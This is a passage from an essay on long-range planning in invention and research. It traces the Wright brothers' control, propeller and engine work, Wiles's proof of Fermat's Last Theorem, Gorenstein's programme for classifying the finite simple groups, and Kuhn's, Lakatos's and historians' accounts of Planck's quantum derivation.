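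The brothers added a fixed vertical tail, which made the problem worse and the glider dangerous. Koskela and Kroll write that the solution came after a sleepless night. The tail would become a movable rudder, with its wires connected to those that warped the wings, so that the two worked together. The idea came suddenly, but the brothers had already defined the problem through repeated flights.

Bradshaw and Lienert seem too generous in saying that the brothers had largely solved the control problem with their kite in 1899. Besides the trouble in 1901, the powered machine of 1904 sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, whatever the operator did, and the brothers did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905. Dividing the aircraft into functions helped them a great deal with lift, but it gave them too much confidence in a control system they had tested mainly in tethered flight.

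The 1902 glider had the new wings and, later, the movable rudder. In September and October the brothers made nearly a thousand glides in it, several longer than 600 feet. Its performance agreed with their tables.

### Propellers and an engine

The Wrights started to design a powered machine before leaving camp in 1902. They estimated that it would weigh about 600 pounds with its operator and need an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. No manufacturer offered an engine they trusted, so they built one with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running in six weeks. It gave 12 horsepower after a minute of running, which allowed them to add about 150 pounds to strengthen the machine.

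The Wright brothers had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers and apply their own air-pressure tables to it, but the engineers had only rules derived from experience. The brothers could not afford a long series of experiments, so they had to work out a theory themselves. They treated the blade as a wing travelling in a spiral, whose lift pushes the aircraft forwards. They argued about it for months, and sometimes each persuaded the other, so they still disagreed. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of their rivals Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley.

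The Wrights set a numerical requirement even for the drive chains. Their design allowed for losing 5% of the power between the engine and the propellers. Chanute told them engineers usually allowed about 20%, which would have used up their whole margin. The brothers hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side, measured the extra weight needed to move it, and again found a loss of 5%.

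Many of the problems at Kitty Hawk in 1903 fell outside the brothers' calculations. Propeller shafts cracked twice, and the sprockets kept working loose until the brothers stuck them on with the cement they used for bicycle tyres. On 17 December they made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

### Explanations of their success

Bradshaw and Lienert attribute the Wrights' speed mainly to functional decomposition. They reject several other explanations, including teamwork, small budgets and skill in building light structures, because rivals had these too. They accept that the emphasis on active control set the Wrights apart, but consider it too specific to explain the brothers' progress with lift and propellers. Their argument explains convincingly why testing whole aircraft gave so little information. It is less conclusive about why the Wrights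 succeeded, because they were the only team to use the method and they also made an unusual choice about control. Cayley had published the division into functions a century earlier, so their rivals could have used it, and Bradshaw and Lienert say that nobody knows why the Wrights used it.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird puts more weight on how the brothers thought about control. As Koskela and Kroll report it, his *Flying bicycles* (2005) treats an analogy as the crucial step. A bicycle is unstable and its rider keeps it upright, so an aeroplane can be unstable too if its pilot can control it. The education researcher Carl Bereiter, whose account they also report, agrees that bicycles mattered but thinks the connection came more from bodily experience than from explicit reasoning. A cyclist on a bumpy street makes constant small corrections, and someone used to that may see a gust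 of wind as a similar problem. This experience would have influenced what the brothers looked for, but it would not have given them a design. Bereiter considers the aeroplane's ability to make banked turns an unintended by-product of their work on control.

Wilbur's lecture partly supports both accounts. He compares learning to fly to riding a difficult horse, and Lilienthal, who had five hours of practice, to a new cyclist sent into a crowded street. But he uses these comparisons to argue for practice, and does not say that bicycles gave him the idea of an unstable aircraft. The textbook summary in Macmillan's *Analogies are often mothers of invention* contrasts the Wrights with competitors who thought of aircraft as like cars. The summary leaves out Lilienthal and Chanute, who were interested in gliding and balance but did not build an aeroplane.

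Koskela and Kroll analyse the case in terms of abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for forming a new idea to deal with something that existing knowledge does not explain. They find many abductions in the Wrights' work, mostly analogies, and propose two further types. Strategic abduction produces an idea about how to organise the work, such as starting with control. They argue that tackling the hardest problem first avoids wasting effort on a design that may prove impossible. Dynamic abduction is the development of an idea over weeks or months, as in the discussions that preceded the twisted box. Koskela and Kroll were partly illustrating categories they had already proposed, so the number of abductions they find is not strong evidence. But their account explains how planning and sudden ideas could work together. The brothers chose which problem to work on, but could not predict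 when or how a solution would occur to them.

### Langley's aircraft

Samuel Langley, the Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had the same goal as the Wrights and far more money. He had also planned how to reach that goal. He published measurements of air pressure, built many small models, and in 1896 flew a steam-powered one more than half a mile. He then built a full-sized version with money from the War Department. He tried to launch it over the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew (White, 2025, *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight?*). It fell into the water, as it had on its first attempt in October.

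The Wrights and Langley both had a goal and a series of subgoals, so having these cannot explain why the Wrights succeeded and Langley did not. Their subgoals were different. According to Bereiter, Langley aimed for stability and overlooked control. His models carried no pilot, so success with them did not prepare him for a machine that someone aboard had to steer. The Wrights thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery "on wings which no one knew how to manage". They were Langley's rivals and wrote this after he had failed, but by 1903 they had made hundreds of glides and his pilot had made none.

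Bradshaw and Lienert add that Langley drew blueprints and gave them to workmen, who often built weak and unstable structures. Langley blamed the launching gear for the failures. Each launch tested the catapult, frame, engine and controls together, so it was hard to establish who was right.

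## Two long proofs: Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

A mathematician trying to prove a theorem usually has a more exact goal than Edison or the Wrights had. Anyone can write down the statement before the work starts, and other mathematicians can check every line of the finished proof. Andrew Wiles spent eight years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly alone. Several hundred people spent about thirty years classifying the finite simple groups, and for the last part of that time they had a plan, which Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1972.

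### From Fermat's equation to elliptic curves

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book in about 1637 that he had a marvellous proof, but nobody has found it. Computers cannot prove the theorem by checking cases, because there are infinitely many. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved it for every prime n up to 100 except 37, 59 and 67, but refining his methods never led to a full proof. Wiles told Raussen (2016), in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that professional mathematicians had almost forgotten the problem by the late twentieth century.

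The route to a proof came from research on elliptic curves and modular forms. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x², with a square on one side and a cube on the other. Number theorists study these equations partly by counting the solutions when the two sides only have to leave the same remainder after division by a prime. For the prime 2, x and y can each be 0 or 1, and all four combinations work.

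A modular form is a function with an extraordinary amount of symmetry, which mathematicians can write as an infinite sum of powers. One of them comes from multiplying out the endless product

X(1 − X)²(1 − X¹¹)²(1 − X²)²(1 − X²²)²(1 − X³)²(1 − X³³)² …

The result begins X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + 2X⁶ − 2X⁷. In *Galois Representations and Modular Forms*, Ribet uses this curve and form as an example of how the two kinds of object can match.

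| Prime p | Solutions of the equation | p minus the number of solutions | Coefficient of Xᵖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The agreement continues for larger primes. Mathematicians call a curve modular if some modular form matches it in this way. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Yutaka Taniyama posed an early version in 1955, and Goro Shimura refined it.

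In 1985 Gerhard Frey suggested how the conjecture could settle Fermat's problem. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p greater than 3, it would give the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Frey argued that this curve would be too strange to be modular, but he could not prove it. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. Every modular form has a level, a whole number (11 in the example above). Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, there would have to be a form of level 2, but no forms of the right kind exist below level 11. So the curve could not be modular. If the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was true, neither the curve nor the solution to Fermat's equation could exist.

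Hardly any of this mathematics was developed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Taniyama and Shimura wanted to understand elliptic curves, and the number theorist Henri Darmon calls the connection to Fermat "seemingly serendipitous". Wiles was also lucky. He had tried to prove the theorem since he was ten but put it aside as a research student at Cambridge, where he took up elliptic curves because his supervisor, John Coates, was working on them. Ribet's last step was partly due to chance too. In NOVA's television documentary *The Proof* (1997), he recalls telling Barry Mazur over coffee that he was trying to extend a partial result. Mazur replied that Ribet had already done it and only needed to add one small piece.

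### Wiles's first approach, 1986 to 1991

The introduction to the published proof, *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995), contains the fullest account of what Wiles did next. Medawar complained that scientific papers hide the thinking behind the work, but Wiles describes his wrong turns over several pages, with dates. He wrote this account after he had succeeded, so hindsight may have influenced his view of which steps mattered, though he had less reason to invent the failures.

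Wiles heard about Ribet's theorem at a friend's house in late summer 1986 and decided at once to prove the conjecture. He needed it only for semistable curves, a large class that includes Frey's. According to the citation for his 2016 Abel Prize, most people thought the conjecture completely inaccessible. Coates did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Wiles gave up his other research and told almost nobody what he was doing. He explained in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that the conjecture was a central problem in number theory, so partial results would be worth having even if he never proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

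Wiles had a goal and the last step of the argument, but no idea how to get there. He told Raussen that he "started off really in the dark" and that nobody knew which branch of mathematics the answer would come from. Mathematicians could state the conjecture in geometric, arithmetic or analytic terms. The only proofs of particular cases used analysis, but Wiles chose arithmetic because he knew it best, a choice he says could have been wrong.

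Wiles's approach used Galois representations. Every elliptic curve has a finite set of special points for each prime p, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle these points. A Galois representation records the shuffling. Further representations do the same for p², p³ and so on, describing the curve in more and more detail. If Wiles could show for a single prime that the whole sequence came from a modular form, the curve would be modular.

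Wiles started with the prime 2, hoping, "rather naively" in his words, that he could use Iwasawa theory, which he had learned from Coates. After several months he realised that 3 would be better, because a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already showed that the first record for 3 was modular in most cases. Wiles could try to work up from there to 9, 27 and higher powers of 3.

At each stage he had to compare all the Galois representations that could suitably extend the first record with the ones that came from modular forms. The second collection lies inside the first, so if they are the same size, every representation is modular. Ribet told NOVA that counting elliptic curves and modular forms directly is an attractive idea "for about thirty seconds", because there are infinitely many of both and nobody knew how to divide them into packets and count those. Wiles found that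 he could count Galois representations instead. This took him three years, according to NOVA, and his early estimates relied on assumptions he considered much too restrictive.

In the late 1980s Wiles restated the problem in terms of two rings, algebraic structures that each encode one of the collections. Mazur had been developing the language for this. The restatement was more natural, but for a long time it made nothing easier. In autumn 1989 Wiles asked a student, Ravi Ramakrishna, to prove a result that would let the method cover a wider class of curves. Ramakrishna finished two years later. The result would help Wiles's proof only if he could make the main argument work, so this is the clearest example of him preparing for a distant step.

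Wiles dates the turning point to spring 1991. Some years earlier, he had been struck by a paper on commutative algebra by Ernst Kunz, which suggested a number he could calculate from each ring. He already had a different number that was useful for comparing rings of a special type. After reading further, he saw that he could use the two numbers together to test whether his two rings were the same. He then needed an upper bound on the size of an object called the Selmer group. Like Edison with the 100-ohm filament, he knew exactly what he needed before he had any way to get it.

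### The gap and the repair

Iwasawa theory did not provide the bound. Wiles had been trying to replace part of the theory with his own technique, which introduced extra "auxiliary" primes, but he could not complete the argument. At a conference in August 1991, Coates told him about a paper by a student, Matthias Flach, who had used ideas from Victor Kolyvagin to take a first step towards such a bound. Wiles dropped his own approach and spent the next year extending Flach's. By autumn 1992 he believed he had the bound.

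Wiles's argument using the prime 3 still did not work for some curves, and he spent several months trying his earlier methods on them. In May 1993, while glancing through a paper by Mazur, he noticed a sentence about a nineteenth-century construction. He realised that he could replace each of these curves with another that had the same record for the prime 5, once he had proved that the other curve was modular. He had been looking for a way to deal with these curves, so this was serendipity only in Merton's broad sense.

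Wiles had confided in a Princeton colleague, Nick Katz, that January. They checked the Flach argument in a graduate course whose vague title hid its purpose. The students gradually stopped coming, leaving only Katz, who found no mistake. Wiles announced the proof at a conference in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993.

Six referees then examined the manuscript, according to Raussen. Katz checked the Flach argument with Luc Illusie, going through it line by line in July and August and e-mailing Wiles a question or two almost every day. One question had no answer, because the construction that was supposed to give the bound was incomplete. Peter Sarnak compared Wiles's attempts to fix it to fitting a carpet too big for the room, where flattening one corner made another pop up. Richard Taylor, Wiles's former student, joined him in January 1994. That spring they tried to devise a different argument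 with the prime 2, but by the end of August they were stuck. Taylor still thought the Flach approach might be saved, so Wiles took one last look at it in September, mainly to state precisely why it failed.

On 19 September Wiles saw that the approach he had abandoned in 1991 would work. He told NOVA that the obstacle to Flach's method was exactly what he needed to complete the earlier approach. The introduction to his paper describes what had changed since he gave it up. In 1992, while working on Flach's method, he had noticed a special set of primes that behaved better than the ones he had used before. At the Cambridge conference Ehud de Shalit told him of a new result about primes of this kind. Early in 1994 Darmon encouraged him to lecture on part of the old argument for another purpose, and in doing so he switched to the special primes "almost unconsciously". Wiles had not collected any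 of this to revive the old approach, but he could put it together because he already understood what the approach lacked. He and Taylor checked the details in a few days and published that part of the argument as a joint paper.

The table sets the main steps of the finished proof against what Wiles had in mind in 1986.

| Step in the finished proof | When Wiles reached it | Position in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
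| Deduce Fermat's theorem from modularity | 1986 | Known, from Ribet |
| Use Galois representations | 1986 | Chosen at the start |
| Begin with the prime 3 | After several months | He intended to use 2 |
| Compare two rings | Late 1980s | Unforeseen; Mazur was still developing the language |
| Test the rings with two numbers | Spring 1991 | Unforeseen |
| Switch from 3 to 5 for the remaining curves | May 1993 | Unforeseen |
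| Obtain the bound with auxiliary primes | September 1994 | Unforeseen, but it grew out of his work on another problem |

Wiles has often compared doing mathematics to exploring a dark mansion. You stumble around the first room until you know where the furniture is, find the light switch after about six months, and then go into the next room, which is also dark. On this description, he could plan only about one room at a time. Nobody could have scheduled a proof under those conditions, because although Wiles believed he was on the right track all along, he told NOVA that the methods he needed for the next step might not exist for another hundred years.

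In another comparison, Wiles told Raussen that a mathematician is like a squirrel who knows there are nuts at the top of one of several very tall trees. Most squirrels keep running thirty feet up one tree and then trying another. Wiles thinks it crucial to rule out the wrong trees and stay with the right one, but in 1991 he himself left an approach that turned out to be right. It would be harsh to call this bad judgement, because he says that arguments like the one that failed have since worked in every neighbouring case, and that nobody can yet explain why the case he needed is different.

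### Classifying the finite simple groups

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the rotations that leave a shape looking the same. A regular hexagon has six of these rotations, which break down into a group of two and a group of three. The five rotations of a regular pentagon don't break down. Groups that don't break down are called simple, and they are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers.

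The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. In *Daniel Gorenstein*, Aschbacher (2016) states that each one is a group of prime order (like the pentagon's rotations), an alternating group (half the ways of rearranging five or more objects), a group of Lie type (made from matrices over a finite number system), or one of 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no natural family.

Nobody could have written down this list when the work began. Mathematicians knew of only five sporadic groups before 1955 and found the other 21 as the work went on. In a 1978 address, Gorenstein described the largest, the Monster, which has more than 10⁵³ elements, and said nobody knew whether it existed. He wondered how anyone could classify the simple groups with no coherent explanation of the sporadic ones. The goal of a complete list was precise in one sense, but unlike Wiles, the group theorists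 did not know exactly what statement they would prove.

Mathematicians did have a method for the search. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from a small part of it, the centralizer of an involution. An involution is an operation that undoes itself when repeated, such as a half turn. Its centralizer consists of the operations that give the same result whether they are done before or after it. Brauer and Kenneth Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can share a given centralizer, so mathematicians could work out which centralizers were possible and then which groups they came from. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in a 255-page paper that every simple group not of prime order contains an involution, so the method could apply to all of them. According to *The Classification*, a page on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, there was usually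 at most one group for each centralizer, but mathematicians found several of the new sporadic groups this way. Each discovery added work, because they then had to check whether the new group could be part of the centralizer in some other unknown group.

### Gorenstein's sixteen steps

Gorenstein trained in algebraic geometry and came to group theory through summer work on codes for the US government. *Gorenstein, Daniel* says he began to form a strategy for the whole classification in the late 1960s. He set it out in sixteen steps in lectures in Chicago in 1972, lectured on it again in London and Israel, and published it in *Finite simple groups and their classification* (Gorenstein, 1974). Aschbacher says some senior people in the field regarded the programme as science fiction.

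Gorenstein wrote down his plan nearly a decade before anyone claimed to have proved the theorem, so historians can compare it with the eventual proof without relying on his memory. Aschbacher judges that the proof was remarkably close to the plan in many respects. Aschbacher was Gorenstein's friend and was writing a memorial, but he also did more of the later work than almost anyone and is specific about where the plan was wrong.

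The eventual proof divides the groups into four parts, according to whether they are small or large and odd or even. "Small" and "large" refer to a rough measure of dimension, and "odd" and "even" to the kind of number system that a group's structure resembles.

| Part | Who dealt with it | Compared with the 1972 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Small, odd | Gorenstein with several collaborators, finished in 1974 | Well under way when he announced it |
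| Large, odd | Many people, from the mid-1970s | Close to the approach he sketched |
| Large, even | Gorenstein and Richard Lyons reduced it to three cases, published in 1983 | Right about the change of method, wrong about a key choice in it |
| Small, even | Geoff Mason, incompletely, and then Aschbacher and Stephen Smith in 2004 | Completed more than twenty years after the announced end |

For the large odd groups, Gorenstein proposed three stages. Mathematicians would first show that certain subgroups did not interfere with the structure of the centralizers, then that some centralizer closely resembled one in a known group, and finally that the whole group must be a known one. He had begun preparing for the first stage before he announced the plan. In 1969 he introduced the signalizer functor, a technique for controlling these subgroups, and others later proved stronger versions of his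 theorem about it.

He expected involutions to become too awkward for the large even groups and thought it would be better to study elements that undo themselves after three repetitions. He was right that a change was necessary, but three was not always the best number, so in their 730-page paper he and Lyons had to choose the prime more carefully for each group.

Gorenstein gave many people problems and suggested how to solve them. They could do useful work on one kind of centralizer without planning the rest of the proof, like the chemist on the Manhattan Project. But he had no authority over them and could not stop them from finding a better route. Michael Aschbacher moved from combinatorics into group theory partly because of a graduate course taught from a draft of Gorenstein's textbook. By the mid-1970s he was finding shortcuts past many of the planned steps, and the work went much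 faster. One of his theorems, published in 1977, identified most of the groups of Lie type in the odd case with a single argument. Gorenstein's plan had shown what the field needed, so a result that covered several steps at once was immediately useful.

### The missing case

According to the description of Gorenstein's 1982 book *Finite Simple Groups*, the classification proof was completed in February 1981 and involved several hundred mathematicians, 300 to 500 papers and between 5,000 and 10,000 journal pages. Some later estimates are higher. The online notes *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* give about 15,000 pages, though they are not strong evidence.

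The proof was not complete. Mason had announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups, which make up most of the small even part. He wrote a manuscript of about 800 pages but never published it. A few people received copies slowly, one section at a time, and years passed before anyone realised that parts were missing. Aschbacher writes that the consensus of 1981 emerged "as if by magic". There were too many papers, too closely connected, for anyone to keep track of them without a detailed outline, and he doubts that one existed, unless Gorenstein had one.

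Gorenstein had seen a danger of this kind in his 1978 address, where he asked who would accept a 5,000-page proof, since people could hardly avoid local errors in very long arguments. But his programme for proving the theorem did not include a comparable plan for checking the proof. The gap in Wiles's proof came to light within a few months because the proof was short enough for a few referees to examine closely, and because Katz kept asking about a step when the answers did not satisfy him. A few referees could not have examined the hundreds of papers in the classification this closely, and some of those papers were still unpublished.

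By the 1990s experts agreed that the proof had a gap. *Quasithin Groups* (1998) reports that work on a new and more general classification started in January 1996. Aschbacher and Smith published it in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. Their work replaced Mason's argument rather than repairing it, and the rest of the classification did not have to change. This was easier because the quasithin groups formed a separate case in the plan.

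Gorenstein had already started a second-generation proof in the early 1980s, recruiting Lyons and Ronald Solomon to help him produce a simpler, self-contained version in one series of books. He died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. In his 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon recalls that Gorenstein called the original effort the Thirty Years' War, starting from Brauer's 1954 address. The revision has now lasted longer. Its tenth volume came out in 2023, and more are to follow. Aschbacher thinks the work would have gone faster if Gorenstein had lived, and worries that the people who understand the original proof are disappearing. The programme may have depended more on its organiser than one would guess from the published plan.

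### Hamilton's programme and Perelman's proof

A mathematician can also finish someone else's plan without that person's direction. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, a possible way to prove that it is. Ricci flow evens out the curvature of a space, roughly as heat evens out the temperature in a metal bar. If it always made a space of the kind Poincaré described round, that space must have been a sphere all along.

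But parts of a space can pinch or stretch out of control before this happens. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow, cutting out the bad region, patching the holes and starting again. This required knowing every shape the bad regions could take. He spent years on the problem but could not rule out one shape, like a long cigar, that would have made the method fail.

Grigori Perelman ruled out the cigar in the first of three papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003, using a new quantity that changes in only one direction during the flow. He then carried out the cutting and restarting that Hamilton had proposed. Other mathematicians spent about three years filling in and checking the details. Perelman knew from Hamilton's plan where the obstacle was, but the plan did not contain the idea that removed it.

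### How far ahead the mathematicians planned

In both projects, long-horizon planning meant keeping a goal fixed for years, sketching a route to it, and repeatedly replanning the next part. When Wiles began, he knew only the end of his argument. Gorenstein's sketch was much fuller, probably because he could draw on nearly twenty years of work with centralizers.

Yet what he did would be difficult to explain without the distant goal. He judged the prime 3, Flach's paper and Mazur's sentence by what they could contribute to a theorem he had not proved. Other specialists could read the same papers, but they were not looking for a way to bound that Selmer group or deal with those remaining curves. The sketch helped him recognise useful results he could not have predicted. This is close to the kind of search Gillen and Barnett describe.

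This kind of planning is also easier in mathematics than elsewhere, because a lemma, once proved, remains true whatever anyone builds on it. The Wrights, by contrast, found that a wing tested by itself could behave differently as part of an aircraft. A mathematician can replace one part of an argument and keep the others. During the year when his proof of Fermat's theorem was in doubt, Wiles had already proved that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves were modular, which nobody had done before. Someone who plans only one step ahead can therefore still accumulate results, as long as they have some reason to think the steps lead towards the goal.

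It is harder to say how much a fixed goal improves the chance of success, because these are famous cases that ended well. Kummer and many others had the same goal as Wiles and did not reach it, and the analysts who worked on modularity also had a definite route. Wiles's eight years of work with arithmetic would have shown the same persistence if the answer had come from analysis.

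## Planck, Einstein and the difference between solving puzzles and changing theories

Wiles and Gorenstein could pursue one goal for years partly because the rules of proof stayed the same. A physicist looking for a new fundamental theory has fewer fixed rules to rely on, because the theory may change which questions make sense and what counts as an answer. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument that such changes differ in kind from ordinary research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). If he is right, scientists can plan ordinary research, which is most of their work, but not changes of theory, which are the most important part.

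### Puzzles, anomalies and crises

Kuhn called ordinary research "normal science". It takes place within a paradigm, the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community accepts. He compared its problems to jigsaw puzzles, which are certain to have a solution and have rules for reaching it. Scientists often know roughly what result to expect, and the challenge is getting it. If they fail, their colleagues blame them and not the paradigm. For much of the eighteenth century, for example, nobody could derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some people proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, which would have changed the rules of the puzzle. But the field kept the law, and in 1750 a mathematician worked out how to apply it.

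An anomaly is a result that the paradigm did not lead scientists to expect. Kuhn illustrated how people miss anomalies with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed subjects a series of playing cards, including oddities such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, most subjects confidently named an ordinary card. Even with forty times the exposure needed to recognise normal cards, they misidentified more than a tenth of the odd ones. Kuhn thought normal science helped scientists notice anomalies, because people who know precisely what to expect can better tell when something has gone wrong.

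If scientists fail to solve important puzzles for long enough, their field enters a crisis. They loosen the rules, argue about fundamentals and try experiments just to see what will happen. A crisis may end in paradigm change, in which the community adopts a new framework and revises its methods and goals along with its theories.

Scientists can plan by specifying a target and working back from it while they stay inside a framework. When they change frameworks, they lack the test that Newell and Simon's account of problem-solving requires, because the new framework helps to set that test. Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm often emerges all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night, and that how a person arrives at it is "inscrutable" and may always be so. He also denied that science as a whole moves towards a goal, and compared it to Darwinian evolution, which produced eyes and hands without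 one.

But Kuhn's definition of a puzzle requires both a clear goal and an assured solution, and a problem can have the first without the second. He said that problems like curing cancer are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Gillen and Barnett use the same example for a task that requires planning, because anyone can say what success would look like. The Wrights also had a clear goal and no assurance that they could reach it. A scientist might therefore be able to aim at a new theory without any guarantee that one exists, as long as they can state in advance some of what it must do.

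### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists had much more foresight than Kuhn allowed. In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters decide not to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. Each programme also has a "positive heuristic", a partly worked-out policy for which problems to work on next and how to improve the theory.

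Lakatos's main example is Newton's theory of the planets. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, made them spin, and let the planets attract one another. He started to worry more about the observations only after this work. Newton knew that each early model was false and knew roughly what would replace it, so Lakatos concludes that he was following a plan rather than reacting to anomalies.

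This would be a very good example of choosing steps to prepare for later ones, but it is hard to know how closely it matches what Newton did. Lakatos wrote what he called rational reconstructions, in which events follow the order that reason would suggest. He says in the same chapter that the chemist William Prout knew his theory of atomic weights faced many anomalies, then admits in a footnote that Prout denied there were any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* reports critics' objection that such history was philosophy with made-up examples.

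Lakatos also left out the stage that matters most here, when the hard core of a programme forms. He says that it develops slowly, by trial and error, and that he will not discuss how. His account explains how scientists can plan once they have a programme, but it doesn't answer Kuhn's claim about where a new framework comes from. The origins of quantum theory and general relativity are a better test, because historians have studied both in detail.

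### Planck's search for irreversibility

A hot object glows, and its colours depend on its temperature. In the mid-nineteenth century Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the radiation inside a closed cavity at a steady temperature, called black-body radiation, has the same spectrum whatever the walls are made of. This meant there must be a universal formula for how much energy the radiation has at each frequency, and physicists spent the next forty years looking for it.

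When Max Planck took up the subject in 1895, he had a larger aim, which was to derive the second law of thermodynamics from the laws of electricity and magnetism. According to the second law, entropy, a measure of disorder, never decreases in an isolated system. Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical explanation for gases allows a decrease but makes it so improbable that nobody will see one. Planck, however, believed that the law had no exceptions. Olivier Darrigol describes this programme in his essay in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000).

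Planck imagined a cavity containing resonators, tiny electrical oscillators that absorb and emit radiation. He wanted to show that they would always bring the radiation to equilibrium. Boltzmann pointed out that this could not follow from the laws of electromagnetism alone, because those laws work equally well backwards in time. Planck also had to assume that irregular details of the radiation would cancel out. By 1899 he thought his theory led to only one possible formula, which Wilhelm Wien had already proposed and which seemed to fit the measurements.

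A few months later, experimenters in Berlin found that Wien's formula failed in the infrared. Planck then recognised that his theory was compatible with infinitely many formulas. He found a better one in October 1900 by looking at how a resonator's entropy S depends on its average energy U. The two are related to temperature by dS/dU = 1/T. For a given frequency, Wien's formula makes the second derivative, d²S/dU², proportional to 1/U, while the new infrared measurements made it proportional to 1/U². Planck wrote down a simple expression that behaves like the first when U is small and like the second when U is large. In modern symbols it is

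d²S/dU² = −k / [U(hν + U)],

where ν is the frequency and h and k are constants. Integrating it and solving for U gives

U = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

The table compares this with Wien's formula, with the average energy of a resonator as a multiple of kT.

| Frequency, as hν/kT | Wien | Planck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.0337 | 0.0339 |
| 10 | 0.000454 | 0.000454 |

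Wien's and Planck's formulas are almost identical at high frequencies, but at the lowest frequency in the table Wien's gives less than a tenth as much energy as Planck's. The Berlin experimenters quickly confirmed Planck's formula. He had reached it by fitting a curve between two known limits, so he still needed to explain why it was true.

Because his resonator model had not told him the entropy, he borrowed a method from Boltzmann, whose statistical view of the second law he still rejected. Boltzmann had related entropy to W, the number of ways of arranging a system, by the equation S = k ln W. To count the arrangements, Planck divided the total energy into P equal elements and shared them among N resonators. The number of ways to do this is

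W = (N + P − 1)! / [(N − 1)! P!].

With three elements and two resonators, for example, W is 4, because the first resonator can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 elements. Boltzmann could make his elements as small as he liked, but an established law of radiation required the size of Planck's to be proportional to frequency. Planck therefore set the energy of each element at E = hν, and calculated h as 6.55 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, about 1% below the modern value. He presented this derivation on 14 December 1900, which many physicists regard as the birthday of quantum theory.

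### Whether Planck meant energy to come in steps

In quantum theory, an oscillator of this kind can have only certain energies, separated by steps of hν. In *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (1961), the historian Martin Klein took Planck's derivation as the first radical step towards this idea. In a 1978 book, Kuhn argued instead that Planck allowed a resonator to have any energy and divided the range of energies into intervals of hν only to count arrangements.

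Kuhn had three main arguments that Planck did not introduce discrete energies in 1900. First, Planck needed the ordinary laws of electromagnetism for another part of his derivation, and they allow energy to vary continuously. Second, Boltzmann, whose method Planck was adapting, had divided a continuous range of energy into intervals. Third, Planck explicitly described his own energy elements as intervals in lectures he published in 1906, which would be odd if he had already made energy discrete. Darrigol adds a sentence from the December paper that historians have rarely quoted. In it, Planck says that if the total energy does not divide exactly by hν, one can take a neighbouring whole number, but there would be no remainder if he had thought energy came only in whole units.

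Klein replied that the quanta were in the theory whether or not Planck recognised them. In 1903 Hendrik Lorentz drew attention to the finite portions of energy, and Paul Ehrenfest and James Jeans did so in 1905. Klein also thought Kuhn tried too hard to portray Planck as consistent, when Planck may not always have been clear about what he was doing.

Darrigol agrees with Kuhn's conclusion but finds a serious flaw in his argument. If Planck had followed Boltzmann faithfully, the size of the elements would have dropped out of the answer, and he would have reached a different formula, now called the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which wrongly predicts more and more energy at higher frequencies. Drawing on work by Allan Needell, Darrigol argues that Planck gave Boltzmann's equation a different meaning. Planck treated W as a measure of disorder inside the resonators and deliberately left their inner workings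 unspecified. Potters argues in *Opening up HPS-debates* that Kuhn's view was closer to this than his critics realised, because Kuhn also said that Planck took over Boltzmann's mathematics without committing himself to a physical picture.

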